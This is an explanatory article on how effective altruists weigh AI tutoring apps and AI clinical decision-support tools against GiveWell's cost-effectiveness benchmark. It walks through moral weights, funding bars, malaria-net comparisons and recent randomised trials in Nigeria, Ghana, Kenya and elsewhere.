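# How Effective Altruists Compare AI-for-Development Projects with GiveWell's Cost-Effectiveness Benchmark

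## What is GiveWell's benchmark, and what must an AI project show to beat it?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out where money or effort does the most good. Many of them give to health programmes in poor countries, where a few dollars can buy a mosquito net or a year of vitamin supplements. Charities and technology companies now also offer donors AI projects to fund in these countries, including tutors (one teaches children to read Hindi), chatbots that answer health questions, and clinical decision support, which is software that advises a health worker on diagnosis, treatment or referral during a visit. To compare the good done by a tutor with that done by a net, donors need a common unit, and effective altruists mostly use one from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

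GiveWell researches programmes in low- and middle-income countries and directs donations to those it finds most cost-effective. According to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026), its grants will exceed $1 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists four charities. The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets, Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine in the four months when malaria peaks, Helen Keller Intl supplies vitamin A, and New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to bring babies in for routine vaccines. GiveWell estimates that the average cost of saving a life through its 2022–2024 grants to these charities ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A to $5,500 for nets.

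Two other organisations make such comparisons. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gives partly through GiveWell and partly through its own riskier grants for policy and science. AIM (Ambitious Impact) is a charity incubator that looks for promising ideas, then trains founders to start charities based on them.

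### The unit of value

No natural exchange rate exists between averting a death and raising someone's income, so GiveWell gives every outcome a moral weight. One unit of value is doubling one person's consumption for one year. On the scale that GiveWell (2025) published, averting a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3 units, averting a newborn's death 84, and averting a five-year-old's death 134. For malaria programmes, the weight that matters most is 116, for averting the death of a child under five from malaria.

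GiveWell measures consumption gains in doublings because an extra dollar does more for a poorer person. Its models use the logarithm of consumption, so going from $1 to $2 a day is worth the same as going from $2 to $4. A 10% rise that lasts one year is worth about 0.14 units.

These weights are judgments rather than measurements. In early 2019 GiveWell still set them by combining the personal views of its staff, which valued averting a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. It then paid the research firm IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who placed more value on averting deaths than the staff had, and the most on averting the deaths of young children. Much of the variation by age comes from a 2020 survey of about 70 large donors. GiveWell remains dissatisfied with the weights, which it regards as the product of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments.

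The benchmark is the good that a dollar does, in these units, when someone gives it as cash to very poor people. GiveWell (2026) counts only the extra consumption and leaves out any effects on health, deaths or the local economy. It estimates what it costs to double, for a year, the consumption of a person living on $2.15 a day, and arrives at about 0.003 units per dollar, or roughly $330 per unit. A year at $2.15 a day comes to $785, but those are purchasing-power dollars. An actual US dollar buys more than twice as much in a poor country, which is presumably why the cost is only $330. The 0.003 is rounded, and GiveWell's spreadsheets have used values up to 0.00335, or about $300 per unit, but the difference is too small to affect anything below.

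### The funding bar

Since May 2026, GiveWell's funding bar has been 6x, meaning it will consider a grant to a programme that is at least six times as cost-effective as the benchmark. Such a programme produces a unit of value for about $55 or less. In November 2025 the bar was 8x, or about $42 per unit (GiveWell, 2025).

The drop reflects GiveWell's finances. GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, so the bar falls when it expects more money (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It thought the change might allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it would otherwise have turned away. An AI project at 7x would have failed in 2025 and would pass now without having improved. However, most of GiveWell's money goes to programmes well above the bar. In its review of 2025, GiveWell (2026) put the average grant dollar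 at 16x.

Combining the weights with the bar gives the most that a project can spend on each outcome and still qualify, supposing that it achieves nothing else:

| Outcome | Moral weight | Cost at the benchmark | Cost at the 6x bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | $330 | $55 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 | $770 | $130 |
| Averting a newborn's death | 84 | $28,000 | $4,700 |
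| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 | $28,700 | $4,800 |
| Averting an under-five death from malaria | 116 | $38,700 | $6,400 |

A health chatbot or clinical tool belongs in the lower rows, but a tutor belongs in the top row because nearly all of its measurable benefit is income the child will earn years later. If a tutor raised a child's adult income by 1% for forty years, the benefit would be about 0.57 units before any discount for the delay, so the tutor could cost at most $32 per child.

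GiveWell has a separate threshold for income, or "livelihoods", programmes. It ordinarily values a life at about 100 income doublings, which had kept most of these programmes below the bar. Some of its donors, staff and intended beneficiaries value income more highly, so in 2025 GiveWell decided to judge livelihoods grants as if a life were worth about 50 doublings. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) gives the bar under those weights as 6x.

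GiveWell's 6x bar for livelihoods programmes looks like the general bar of about 10x that it was using in 2024, adjusted for a donor who puts more weight on income. Raising that weight doesn't change the multiple of a programme that produces only income, since the benchmark is income too, but it lowers the multiples of the health programmes competing for the same money. In GiveWell's example, a donor who doubles the value of income should be indifferent between a livelihoods programme at 6x and a life-saving one at 10x. The same arithmetic applied to today's general bar would give a livelihoods bar of about 3.6x, or $93 per doubling. GiveWell was still using 6x for livelihoods in the page it published in May 2026, so a tutor should be held to $55 per doubling, though the backers of one at 4x or 5x could fairly argue that the threshold is out of date.

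### How the other two bars compare

Coefficient Giving compares the value of each dollar it grants with the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it cut its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x on this scale. A health programme meets the new bar if it adds a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. Coefficient Giving puts the new bar at roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units, somewhat lower than GiveWell's own 6x.

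The conversion between Coefficient Giving's and GiveWell's estimates is approximate. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which each organisation's researchers estimated the value of the other's grants. Their estimates for GiveWell's grants were close, but GiveWell valued Coefficient Giving's grants at roughly a third of what Coefficient Giving did, and the conversion uses a figure midway between the two. An AI project with a plausible mechanism but little evidence is the kind of grant they would disagree about. Coefficient Giving also gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, and its conversion assumes that 77% of the benefits are to health. For an AI tutor, whose benefits are all to income, the same formula gives about 5.4x instead of 4.5x.

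AIM asks for one income doubling per $30. If its doubling were the same as GiveWell's unit, that would be about 11x the benchmark, nearly twice GiveWell's bar. The two units are close but not identical. AIM counts one doubling when the present value of the rise in a person's lifetime earnings equals what they would have earned in a single year. (On one reading of its definition, the rise must equal two years' earnings, which would make the bar stricter still.) GiveWell measures consumption year by year on a logarithmic scale. If someone's income rises by 10% for ten years, the gain is one doubling by AIM's method and about 1.4 units by GiveWell's, ignoring discounting. For the small, lasting gains that education is supposed to produce, AIM's $30 could therefore be nearer 16x than 11x.

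AIM's estimates also tend to be for charities that nobody has started yet, and the ranges are wide. For example, it estimated that teaching children in groups by level instead of age would cost $12 to $45 per doubling in the Philippines, depending on how much income it assumed better test scores bring.

### What "better than cash" can mean

Before November 2025, GiveWell expressed its cost-effectiveness estimates as multiples of "cash", meaning GiveDirectly's programme of unconditional transfers of about $1,000 to poor households in five African countries. GiveWell had set the value of that programme at 1. In 2024, GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* concluded that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, with country estimates from 2.6x in Kenya to 3.8x in Malawi.

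The largest part of the revision came from counting benefits to people who didn't receive transfers. Recipients spend the money at their neighbours' shops and mills, and in a trial in western Kenya, Egger and colleagues found $2.50 of economic activity for every dollar given out. GiveWell also credited the transfers with fewer child deaths, and concluded that recipients in the newer countries were poorer than it had assumed and that their gains faded more slowly.

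GiveWell kept the benchmark's old value for a year after its estimate of cash transfers rose. In November 2025 it redefined the benchmark by consumption alone and no longer tied it to GiveDirectly. The number hardly moved, so old and new multiples remain comparable. However, people still say "times cash", which can now mean multiples of the benchmark or of GiveDirectly's actual transfers. To beat the benchmark, an AI project must produce a unit for less than $330. To beat GiveDirectly's transfers, it must do so for less than roughly $85 to $110, and to beat GiveWell's funding bar, for less than $55. A project at 3x the benchmark therefore does about as well as handing out the money, while one at 5x beats cash but falls short of the funding bar.

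### Malaria nets as the comparison

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to supply nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths and estimates its cost-effectiveness at 16 times the benchmark (*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)*, 2026).

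Dividing the money by the deaths gives about $4,100 per death averted. If all of those deaths are young children's, valued at 116 units each, a dollar produces 0.028 units of value, or a little over 9x. The rest of the 16x has to come from other benefits and from adjustments elsewhere in the model. Children who escape malaria tend to earn more as adults, and GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* puts such long-term income effects at 20–30% of the benefits of its top charities. Including them would bring the total to 12x or 13x. GiveWell does not itemise the rest in its summary of the grant.

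This result depends heavily on the moral weight given to a child's death. At the 48 units that GiveWell's staff assigned in early 2019, the deaths averted would by themselves come to about 4x, below today's bar. The facts are uncertain too. GiveWell's range from the 25th to the 75th percentile is 5.4x to 20.8x, so the low end of even this grant is just under the bar. To match the best guess for nets, an AI project has to produce a unit of value for about $21.

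### What GiveWell takes off an estimate

Nets reach 16x after a series of deductions, and an AI project's multiple is comparable only if someone has made the same ones.

GiveWell discounts the results of studies it does not fully trust. Preliminary results from Kenya implied that GiveDirectly's cash transfers cut deaths among children under five by 46%. GiveWell halved that figure because outside researchers had not yet scrutinised the work, nobody could fully explain how cash would have such an effect, and the figure implied that these poor households had lower child mortality than the average Kenyan household.

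GiveWell also asks whether a result will hold somewhere new. Trials in several countries had shown that nets work, but for its DRC grant GiveWell wanted local evidence. Net campaigns in the DRC reach provinces at different times. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell's researchers compared neighboring households on either side of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower after a campaign. GiveWell then hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

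GiveWell then subtracts what would have happened anyway. The grant pays for 92 million nets at $3 each, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million of them are additional, so each additional net costs $6. This is mainly because the Global Fund, the largest malaria funder, would otherwise have spent some of its own money on nets. GiveWell also adjusts for loss, use and wear. It assumes that 8% of nets are lost on the way and that 87% of young children sleep under one after a campaign, and it finds that about half the nets wear out within 18 months.

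AI projects have their own versions of each of these. Some children stop opening the app. A mother who asks a charity's chatbot about a fever might otherwise have asked a free one or a nurse. By the time a funder pays to expand the project, the company may have replaced the model that researchers tested.

GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. It uses them to find large differences and to judge whether a programme clears the bar. An AI tutor at 7x and a bednet programme at 9x are practically equal, and when estimates are that close, GiveWell relies on other factors, such as an organisation's track record. It also funds some pilots and trials for what it may learn from them.

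Estimates of income gains are less certain than estimates of health gains. In GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, points out that a measles vaccine works the same way in Nigeria as in Kenya and that a blood test can detect malaria, whereas income is hard to measure and depends on the local economy. Adam Salisbury, who runs the livelihoods work, adds that the return to education is in effect a price that changes with the supply of skilled workers and the demand for them, so one generation's return may not hold for the next. Researchers funded by GiveWell are now tracing children from education trials of fifteen or twenty years ago to learn whether early gains in reading and arithmetic led to higher wages. Until they report, any estimate of a tutor's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the benchmark includes a guess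 about how much a child's better test scores will raise their earnings as an adult.

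## Can AI tutors reach the bar?

*Teaching Hindi Literacy with an AI tutor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a reading app for Indian children could produce one income doubling for $5. AIM's bar is $30 per doubling, and GiveWell's is about $55. If the estimate is right, the app would be about 67 times as cost-effective as the benchmark and four times as cost-effective as malaria nets.

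The author works for DEVI Sansthan, an Indian education charity with a paper-based reading programme called ALfA. The app would turn ALfA's lessons into 15-minute daily sessions at home on a parent's phone. An AI voice would ask the child questions, correct mistakes and adjust the difficulty. When the post appeared, the team was still working on an English prototype.

### How the Hindi tutor gets to $5

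The estimate starts from a cost of $4 per child and a learning gain of 0.4 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out test scores are, which lets researchers compare gains across tests. The author assumes that each SD raises lifetime income by 10%, so 0.4 SD raises it by 4%. Over a 40-year career, that is 1.6 years' income. He halves this because the money arrives far in the future, which leaves 0.8 years' income, or 0.8 doublings, per child. Dividing $4 by 0.8 gives $5 per doubling. The halving is about right, because at his discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of equal gains are worth 58% of their total to someone starting work today and 43% to a child who will start in ten years.

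GiveWell's logarithmic scale would raise the 67x multiple to about 94x. This section uses the simpler method for the multiples below and adds the logarithmic result where it would change the conclusion.

The author assumes a three-in-four chance that the project fails, and the $5 already accounts for it. He counts 40 million Hindi-speaking children who struggle to read and expects a successful app to reach 20% of them, or 8 million. Multiplying by the one-in-four chance of success gives 2 million expected users, and dividing his $8 million budget by that number gives the $4 per user. Dividing the 67x by four to account for the risk of failure would therefore count that risk twice.

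A commenter with a career in software found the $5 suspicious and doubted that $2 million would pay for a good app. The author replied that two colleagues were coding it for free and that AI had made the work faster than they expected. The commenter also expected marketing and distribution to be expensive, for which the author had budgeted $3 per user, roughly what the paper programme costs. If the app succeeded and reached 8 million children, that would come to $24 million, so the $6 million in his budget makes sense only as an average over success and failure.

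The author had counted only five years of users because better competitors might soon make the app obsolete, and he was willing to cut that to three. He conceded the other two objections, that nobody had tested the app itself and that children might not use it. In Indian slums, he had mostly seen children use smartphones for games and social media. He had been tempted to lower his estimate of the chance of success until the total looked more believable, but thought that adjusting inputs to reach a plausible answer would undermine the exercise.

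Any single input would have to be wrong by a factor of 11 to bring the estimate down to GiveWell's 6x. Several smaller errors could do it together:

| Inputs | Cost per doubling | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| As in the proposal | $5 | 67x |
| App reaches 2% of the children instead of 20% | $16 | 20x |
| Each SD raises income by 3.3% instead of 10% | $15 | 22x |
| Learning gain of 0.1 SD instead of 0.4 | $20 | 17x |
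| 3.3% per SD and a gain of 0.1 SD | $61 | 5.5x |
| The same, and half the children learn nothing | $121 | 2.7x |

The 2% is an illustration and assumes distribution costs stay at $3 per user. The 0.1 SD is the average gain in large trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, and the 3.3% comes from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, whose reasoning is explained below. On GiveWell's logarithmic scale, the last two rows become about 8x and 4x. The app is cheap enough to remain cost-effective under much more pessimistic assumptions about how much children learn, provided that they use it.

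Getting children to use the tutor may be the biggest problem. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI literacy platform in which some elementary pupils worked alone and others had an adult present to keep them engaged. Nearly half of those working alone never opened the platform, even though they had dedicated session time, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult present raised average use by only one to four minutes. The Hindi proposal assumes 15 minutes a day, at home, on a phone that also has games.

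### What the trials found

The proposal's figure of 0.4 SD blends 0.48 from trials of the paper programme, which teachers deliver in schools, with 0.36 from a review of educational software. The proposal relies on trials in Nigeria and Ghana for evidence that AI itself can teach.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers randomly assigned 1,328 volunteers from nine public secondary schools, most of them about 15 years old, to the programme or to their normal classes alone. In twelve 90-minute English sessions, pairs of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the students on task. Attendance averaged 72%.

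Students in the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the control group had little reason to learn. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD. The students also scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material, and this is probably the most reassuring result in the paper.

Only 759 of the 1,328 students took the final test, 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group. When De Simone and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for this, the English gain fell to 0.19 SD. Leaving out the largest school cut the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. The control group also had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of 18 hours of supervised English.

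Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor, with 637 students at Rising Academies schools in Ghana. Students who had Rori for an hour a week gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 for the control group, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. About 25% of the students dropped out of the study, mostly because they attended school irregularly.

In a trial in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues let high-school students practise maths with GPT-4. According to the summary in *Verified, not generated* (2026), students with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse in the exam, when they no longer had the tool. A version with safeguards, built to act as a tutor, largely avoided this harm. The Nigerian prompts likewise told Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply hand over answers.

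The trials published in 2026 had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind tested Gemini's guided-learning mode for eight weeks with 1,763 students in 12 schools. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), maths scores rose by 0.26 SD, and the students who were already strongest gained the most. Stronger students had also gained more in Nigeria.

The longest trial found much smaller gains. *One Click Away* followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years while randomly chosen students used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in their remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* studied about 450 undergraduates over a semester and found no significant effect on anything it measured.

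There is little evidence on whether gains last. The Nigerian students took their test within a day of the final session. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments, includes one small trial that retested its students. The 69 young programmers in that trial did far better while they had an AI coding tool (1.67 SD) but no better on a test without it. A week later they were perhaps 0.4 SD ahead on one task, a marginal result. A funder who expects the gains to raise income for forty years would want a longer follow-up.

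### Why the Nigerian programme misses the bar

The pilot in Nigeria cost $48 per student. Under the Hindi proposal's conversion, a gain of 0.23 SD becomes 2.3% more income for 40 years, or 0.46 doublings after discounting. That is about $104 per doubling, or 3.2x the benchmark (about 4.5x on the logarithmic scale). This arithmetic is only illustrative because it applies one project's assumptions to another's results, but it suggests that the pilot did about as well as GiveDirectly's cash transfers and fell short of GiveWell's bar.

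De Simone and colleagues report a benefit-cost ratio of 161 to 260. Two choices explain most of the gap between that ratio and the programme's multiple of GiveWell's benchmark. They had no Nigerian data on how much learning gains raise wages, so they used Kenyan data and concluded that the English gain would raise wages by 14%. That works out at nearly 60% per standard deviation, six times the Hindi proposal's assumption. They also counted benefits in dollars, to people who would otherwise earn at least $2,800 a year. A dollar does much more good for the far poorer people in GiveWell's benchmark. Even with the 14% wage gain, the programme would come to about 19x.

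A programme can therefore be one of the best in education and still miss the bar. Half of the education trials in low- and middle-income countries find gains of 0.10 SD or less, so 0.23 SD is a good result, and De Simone and colleagues calculate that $100 buys the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling. However, such rankings compare education projects only with each other. Under GiveWell's weights, averting one young child's death from malaria is worth as much as the income gains of about 250 of these students. Their places would cost $12,000, while averting the death with nets would cost about $4,100.

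A second round could reuse the lesson materials, which would lower costs and might bring the programme close to the bar. At 0.23 SD, the programme would reach 6x if it cost $25 per student, and the pilot's variable costs were $27. (De Simone and colleagues also mention a marginal cost of $9, which they don't explain in their cost table.) They predict that a full school year would raise scores by at least 1.2 SD for $124 per student, which would come to 6.5x. But this assumes that students keep learning at the same rate for six times as long as the period studied.

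### From test scores to income

GiveWell assigns no value to test-score gains in its estimates because so few studies follow children from an education programme into adult work. The main argument against that policy is in Founders Pledge's *Education*, by Vadim Albinsky.

Albinsky gathers five kinds of evidence, each of which implies that income rises with test scores:

| Evidence | Rise in income per SD |
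|---|---|
| Better classrooms in the United States | 12% |
| Preschools in the United States | 16% |
| Vouchers and scholarships in Colombia, Chile and Ghana | 19% |
| Comparisons of adults with different scores | 22% |
| Comparisons of growth across countries | 28% |

One of the classroom studies followed 2.5 million American children and found that teachers who raised scores by 0.1 SD also raised later incomes by 1.2%. The mean of the five averages is a 19% income gain per SD. Albinsky multiplies this by 17.5% to get 3.3% per SD, because these studies may not apply to the programmes a donor could fund.

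Albinsky took the size of that cut largely from GiveWell, which counts only 13% of the income gains that one long-running Kenyan study found from deworming. He judged the evidence for education to be slightly stronger overall. Part of his argument is that if GiveWell credits malaria prevention and deworming with higher adult incomes on imperfect evidence, it should do the same for education. Among the programmes he found with data on both test scores and incomes, every one that raised test scores also appeared to raise incomes.

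*Gatekept*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, accepts the general approach but finds the evidence weaker than Albinsky suggests. The American studies are the most rigorous, but about 45% of workers in rich countries have high-skill jobs, compared with 10% in poor countries, so better-educated children in poor countries may have fewer such jobs to move into. The study of Chile's vouchers controlled for literacy, which makes it a poor guide to the value of literacy. The Colombian study counted only formal earnings, and 30% of its sample never appeared in formal employment records.

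The Ghanaian scholarship trial is the best of the studies in poorer countries, but its results have changed over time. Eleven years after it began, recipients earned 2.5% more than the control group. After fifteen years they earned 11% more, with a confidence interval from −1% to 23%. About half of the gain came from getting government jobs that someone else would otherwise have had. *Gatekept* keeps the 3.3% because there is no better estimate, and calculates that scripted lesson plans for teachers would reach 4x to 13x at $8 to $15 per student. It also notes that income may be only part of the benefit. In Ghana, the children of women who had received scholarships were 45% less likely to die before age three, although that result narrowly misses statistical significance.

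At 3.3% per SD, the Nigerian pilot comes to about 1x. Founders Pledge would also shrink the learning gain, since small trials tend to find larger effects than big ones. For a trial of this size, it averages the result with 0.1 SD, which would cut the gain from 0.23 SD to about 0.17 SD and put the pilot slightly below the benchmark.

Founders Pledge nevertheless estimates one software project at 11x. Imagine Worldwide supplies primary schools in Malawi with solar-powered tablets that teach reading and arithmetic, at about $15 per child per year. Five trials found an average gain of 0.33 SD, which Founders Pledge reduces to about 0.2. With 3.3% per SD, the Hindi proposal's method would give about 3x, and *Gatekept*'s more generous assumptions would give about 6x. Much of the remaining difference is presumably due to the Malawian government's stated plan to take over the programme after 2028.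 Founders Pledge gives that a 50% chance of happening in full, and credits donors with some of what the government would then spend.

Imagine Worldwide is now expanding to all of Malawi's primary schools, where results may be weaker than in small trials. Imagine Worldwide (2024) described its results after the first year in 500 schools as "consistently positive, although not always statistically significant". *Last Mile Education Technology* (Gray-Lobe et al., 2026) is the registration of a randomized trial in 348 schools that runs until January 2028 and should detect gains of 0.12 SD or more. The trial will measure learning but not income. To study income, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have backed a follow-up of children who took part in a preschool trial in Mozambique between 2008 and 2010. The researchers hope to finish collecting data by mid-2027.

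### What AI adds to older software

Imagine Worldwide's tablets use adaptive software, which chooses exercises to match each child's level and doesn't need a chatbot. Such software produced similar gains before ChatGPT existed. In an Indian trial published in 2019, Muralidharan and colleagues found that four and a half months of after-school sessions raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi. The Nigerian, Ghanaian and Sierra Leonean results are all in that range, although the Nigerian programme lasted only six weeks. *One Click Away* found that the gains from Khanmigo were similar to those from ordinary Khan Academy practice.

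A chatbot may even lack the older adaptive programs' ability to select the next problem based on how each student works. The Hechinger Report quotes Chung, a researcher whose team builds tutors for a Python course, as saying that students "usually don't know what they don't know" and so can't ask a chatbot the right questions. The team added a separate algorithm to select the problems.

The clearer advantage of AI tutors is that they cost less to develop. A general-purpose model can explain a topic without the large bank of graded questions that adaptive software needs, and Copilot was free. But software is a small part of the cost of teaching children in poor countries. The $48 in Nigeria went mainly on lesson materials, training and payments to teachers, and benefits for the students who took part. In Malawi, the budget has to cover tablets, solar panels and training. The Hindi app looks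 much cheaper because it would run on phones that families already own, without a teacher in the room, but these are also reasons to doubt that children would use it.

### Income forecasts and AI progress

A ten-year-old who learns to read with an app in 2026 will start work in about 2036, and the estimate counts her extra income until about 2076. According to the Hindi proposal, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make most cost-effectiveness estimates in global development worthless, and it is unclear whether AGI would raise or lower the return to education. This uncertainty affects estimates for tutors more than those for bed nets, because the benefits of tutoring come later.

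The estimates depend on people who read and calculate better continuing to earn more than people who don't. AI could narrow that gap by doing clerical work or reading aloud to people who can't read, or widen it if literate workers get more out of the tools. Economic growth alone would not make the estimates wrong, because they measure proportional gains, and a 4% gain counts the same at any income. Some effective altruists expect growth from AI to reduce the value of any programme whose benefits take decades to arrive. Others reply that the gains from earlier technologies took a long time to reach the poor.

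If the premium disappeared after a worker's first ten years, about 37% of the discounted benefit would remain. The estimate for the Hindi tutor would fall from 67x to 25x, and the estimate for the Nigerian pilot from 3.2x to 1.2x. A funder who saw a 50% chance of this happening would cut the estimate for any tutor by about a third.

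## Can health chatbots and clinical AI tools reach the bar?

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving commissioned a search for AI health projects that might deserve funding. Rethink Priorities' resulting report, *AI for Health. Landscape review to identify promising areas for impact*, appeared in 2026. Over about a week, the researchers listed 258 organisations working on AI in health. They then used chatbots and their own checks to judge which ones used frontier AI, meaning large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) and similar general-purpose systems. They judged that 73 very likely did, and could confirm that 25 of those worked in low- and middle-income countries.

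Rethink Priorities also built rough cost-effectiveness models for a selection of organisations, and the highest estimate was more than a thousand times the lowest. If the best organisation matched malaria nets at 16x the benchmark, the worst would be below 0.02x. Rethink Priorities did not publish results for individual organisations, because the models were exploratory and some assumptions could change the results a lot. The review therefore does not show that any AI tool beats GiveWell's charities, and is more useful for its findings about which kinds of tool could.

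### Which kinds of tool look promising

Rethink Priorities was least hopeful about apps that try to change patients' behaviour, for example by reminding them to take their medicine. The effects tend to be small and to fade, and the cost per user is high relative to the benefit. Even when people change their habits, their risk of disease often falls only slightly.

Tools for diagnosis, outbreak detection and decision support looked stronger. For many of these, most of the estimated benefit came from testing or treating more patients, and less from greater accuracy. CAD4TB, for example, is software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. In a test on 5,565 X-rays from Pakistan, it did about as well as expert radiologists. The software would add little in a hospital that already has radiologists, but a clinic without one can use it to screen people who would otherwise go unscreened.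 Greater accuracy can still save money, since every false alarm leads to another test or an unnecessary course of treatment.

These tools help only if clinics and health officials can act on what the software finds. EPIWATCH, which scans news and social media for signs of outbreaks, picked up a Legionella outbreak in Argentina six days before the World Health Organization did. Earlier detection saves lives only if health officials respond sooner, and Rethink Priorities found that researchers rarely document whether they do. Similarly, Kudymowa argues in *What does AI progress mean for health systems* that if a screening tool finds more sick people than the available staff and drugs can treat, patients will wait for treatment instead of diagnosis.

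A donor also has to ask what their money adds. The company that makes CAD4TB supports itself without donations, so a grant might pay for X-ray readings that would have happened anyway. Rethink Priorities thought outbreak detection and tools for community health workers were more likely to need donors, because the commercial market for them is weak.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

The best-studied decision-support tool is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. As they type their notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks their work in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

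In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics and reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who judged the errors, and took part in the analysis.

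These physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without seeing the patients or knowing which clinicians had used AI. Their judgments are evidence about the quality of the recorded care, but better recorded care may not avert a death. Most people who visit a primary care clinic will recover whatever the clinician does, some errors are harmless, and some patients don't follow the corrected advice. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

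Getting clinicians to use the tool also took work. In the first month, those who had it left nearly as many serious warnings unresolved as those who didn't. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The benefits grew after that, but a funder would have to pay for the coaching as well as the software.

### Did patients get better?

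*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a second trial at Penda, which ran from April to July 2025 and measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups of clinicians worked in different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. This rules out a large effect, at least in these clinics and over two weeks.

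As in the earlier study, experts who read the notes preferred those written with AI and were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But AI made no clear difference to how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children, which are some of the areas where better decisions might save lives.

Part of the reason may be that clinicians often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A better model wouldn't by itself fix this, though GPT-4o is now far behind the best ones. Penda may also have had less to gain than most clinics, because it already audited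 its clinicians' work and an older system of computerised reminders, with no AI, had helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

A trial in Nigeria casts some doubt on whether better notes mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on community health workers, who have less training than physicians, at two clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

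The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to review the notes for 59 of the patients. These doctors, who had not met the patients, found that the share of treatment plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower with AI assistance. For the same patients, the physicians on site found a drop of about four points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians on site may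 have known which patients were unlikely to stick to more aggressive treatment. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the error reductions at Penda, which also came from doctors reading notes.

### How much can a tool cost per visit?

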